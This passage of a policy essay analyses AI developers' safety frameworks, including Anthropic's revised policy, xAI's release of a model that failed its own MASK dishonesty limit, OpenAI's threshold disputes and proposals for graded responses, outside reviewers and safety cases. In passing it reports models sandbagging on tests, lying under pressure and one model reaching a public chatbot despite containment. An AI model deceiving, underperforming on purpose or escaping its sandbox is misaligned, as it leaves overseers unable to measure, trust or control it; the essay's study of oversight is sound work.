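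The rule should therefore specify what the company will do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic chose caution in 2025, which was reasonable because the safeguards proved practical. A long pause is harder to justify on the same evidence. Karnofsky thinks outsiders would probably see a company that paused alone in these circumstances as raising a false alarm. He may be right about public opinion, but the pause would still prevent the company's own model from doing harm while the company looked for better evidence.

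Under OpenAI's framework, if a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, the company should find a way to bring out its full ability or assume a conservative upper limit on that ability. Developers could adopt the same default whenever a test leaves unclear whether the model has reached a threshold.

### Pressure to declare a model below the threshold

Even a clear threshold depends on someone being willing to say that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's old policy was generally understood to require security against state-backed attackers once a model reached the higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

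Karnofsky says that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He has some reason to emphasise the pressure, because his account supports a revision that he led. But the account is embarrassing for Anthropic, which was asking the public to trust its assessments, and one would expect such pressure when a company judges its own results on a test it badly needs to pass.

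Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold. This makes honest assessments easier, and Karnofsky expects more candid Risk Reports now that they no longer have to show that the company has met a particular standard. But the change also removes much of the protection the threshold was supposed to provide. In clinical trials, the consequences stay in place, and people who don't lose money if the trial stops make the assessment. An AI developer could do the same, although it would need reviewers who understood its models well enough.

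OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, which shows that developers sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold even when doing so is expensive. But the consequences were milder than those Karnofsky worried about, since OpenAI could still sell most of the model's capabilities.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Sometimes a developer measures a model honestly and then fails to act on the result. The best-documented example is xAI. On 20 August 2025, it published a framework under which a model had to lie less than half the time on the MASK benchmark to be deployed (xAI, 2025). MASK compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally.

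Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, and xAI released the model anyway. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says xAI justified the release by arguing that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model.

The figures are right, but xAI does not claim an exemption or mention the threshold in the card. It says the result raises no serious concerns because it does not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But it also says there that it ran the test because customers could use the model for general chat, which weakens this defence. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own than in one that only talks.

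xAI might have defended the release under another part of its framework, which allows that for some types of release the benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. The card does not invoke it. So xAI released a model that failed its own published condition, without saying so. An announced exemption would at least have given outsiders an argument to examine.

The limit may have been of little use. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Even so, if a company disregards an easy condition within a week, outsiders have little reason to expect it to meet a harder one.

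xAI (2025) kept the limit in a new framework that December. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) then measured honesty with a modified version of MASK. The new test may be better, but a limit chosen for the old one says little about a score on the new one. In the framework that took effect in June 2026, xAI's section on loss of control refers only to "a set of benchmarks", and its final decision on release also reflects an overall judgment of the evidence.

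Gallagher reports that another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. A score that close is hard to interpret because a model can pass by chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that lies 51% of the time has about a one in four chance of scoring below 50%. If its developer tested five such versions on fresh questions and released the first to pass, at least one would pass about three times in four. Clinical researchers face the same problem when they repeat analyses, and a developer could borrow their solutions by fixing the number of attempts in advance or requiring a wider margin.

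### Disputed wording

xAI's number at least let outsiders see that it had missed its target. According to METR, most developers rely less on quantitative benchmarks, and Microsoft says that qualitative thresholds give it important flexibility while methods of assessing risk are still developing. The drawback is that a developer can argue about whether it has reached one.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as High for cybersecurity. Gallagher writes that the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording of its policy was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

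The critics have the better reading, because OpenAI's framework requires such safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability and attaches no condition about autonomy. The adjacent description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's reading some support. But that reading would make the safeguards depend on a measurement that OpenAI could not reliably make, and a company should not assume that its model lacks an ability the company can't measure.

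Google had a similar dispute over when to repeat its tests. Its framework calls for an evaluation when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. That February it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had also run additional evaluations before launch. There would have been less to dispute if the framework had specified how large an increase requires a new evaluation, though a developer would still have to choose which test to measure the increase on.

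### Graded responses and expiry dates

A rule can reduce the harm from ambiguous results by setting different actions for different results. Suppose the developer runs ten independent tests, and unsound safeguards fail each test 60% of the time while sound ones fail 40% of the time. The developer could cancel the release after five or more failures. Or it could go ahead after three or fewer, cancel after seven or more, and pause to find a better test after four to six.

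| Rule | Safeguards | Go ahead | Pause | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Sound | 63% | – | 37% |
| Single threshold | Unsound | 17% | – | 83% |
| Graded response | Sound | 38% | 56% | 5% |
| Graded response | Unsound | 5% | 56% | 38% |

The graded rule lowers the chance of releasing a model with unsound safeguards from 17% to 5%, and the chance of wrongly cancelling one with sound safeguards from 37% to 5%. However, it leads to a pause in more than half of cases, and if no better test exists, the pause only postpones the same decision. But a smaller first step puts less pressure on the assessors, who don't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping for years.

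An expiry date lets a developer drop a commitment that no longer makes sense. If managers can reopen a commitment whenever they like, they will tend to do so when keeping it is burdensome. If they must renew or drop it on a fixed date each year, and keeping it is burdensome for two months of the year, the date has a one in six chance of falling in those months. The rule should also prevent a commitment from expiring once its trigger has been met, because otherwise a developer could avoid acting on it by waiting for the date to pass.

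### Outside reviewers

Anthropic requires outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. They will see the reports with few or no redactions and publish a comprehensive assessment. In February, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require outside review, but it was running pilots. Karnofsky thinks outside review could have a very large effect, though he calls it "quite experimental".

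These reviewers would have less influence than a clinical trial's monitoring board if they saw the evidence only after Anthropic had made its decision. It would be better if testers reported to the reviewers directly during a run, and if the company could continue against their advice only by publishing its reasons.

Gallagher argues that review is not enough if companies write the standards themselves. She points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's SB 53, and says it sets risk tiers without binding safeguards. An auditor could truthfully find that Anthropic had complied with that document. She proposes a system like American accounting, in which a non-profit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists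 should lead. Gallagher's proposal partly answers this objection because technical experts would write the rules, though they would not work for the companies that have to follow them.

The law's penalties are also small. Gallagher gives SB 53's maximum fine as $1 million per violation. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example loses $25 million for each week of delay, so waiting seven hours would cost it more than the maximum fine for one violation.

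### Public goals in place of duties

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces some duties with public goals. Karnofsky argues for this change by describing how the old policy worked inside the company. He says the standard that led to its ASL-3 classifiers was ambitious but achievable, and it got teams across the company to cooperate. The requirements for the higher safety levels were so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or improve security gradually and hope for more time.

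Anthropic says its goals may change, but that it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. It met its goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards early, but Anthropic chose that goal itself, and meeting it proves little if it was easy. When Anthropic changes a goal, outsiders will need to see the old wording, the new wording and the reason to judge whether the change improves the plan or just reflects a missed target.

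Public goals are suited to building safeguards but are less useful for deciding what to do when a safeguard is missing. A goal to finish a classifier by January does not determine whether the model may be released in February without it. Karnofsky accepts that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than having to stop training, but thinks realistic goals may make up for this. He wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy requiring it to stop. OpenAI's delay of Astra six months later is some evidence against him, although a few weeks may not count as significant.

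### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require developers to stop a frontier training run unless they could explain, in safety documentation, why continuing was safe. This reverses the usual default, in which training continues until someone shows that a trigger condition has been met.

A safety case could also provide triggers for stopping. Suppose the case for a training run depends on the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. If the model then gets through to a public chatbot, as one did that month, the claim is false, and permission to train could lapse automatically, without anyone having to decide how serious the incident was. The developer would have to mark in advance which claims are essential to the case.

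By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed its releases. But it wrote only that its internal advisory group "may" review its decisions about whether the protections at each stage are sufficient. A safety case that the company writes and approves itself could become a formality, particularly late in an expensive training run. The requirement would be much stronger if someone with no stake in the model had to approve the case and each approval covered only a few weeks of training.
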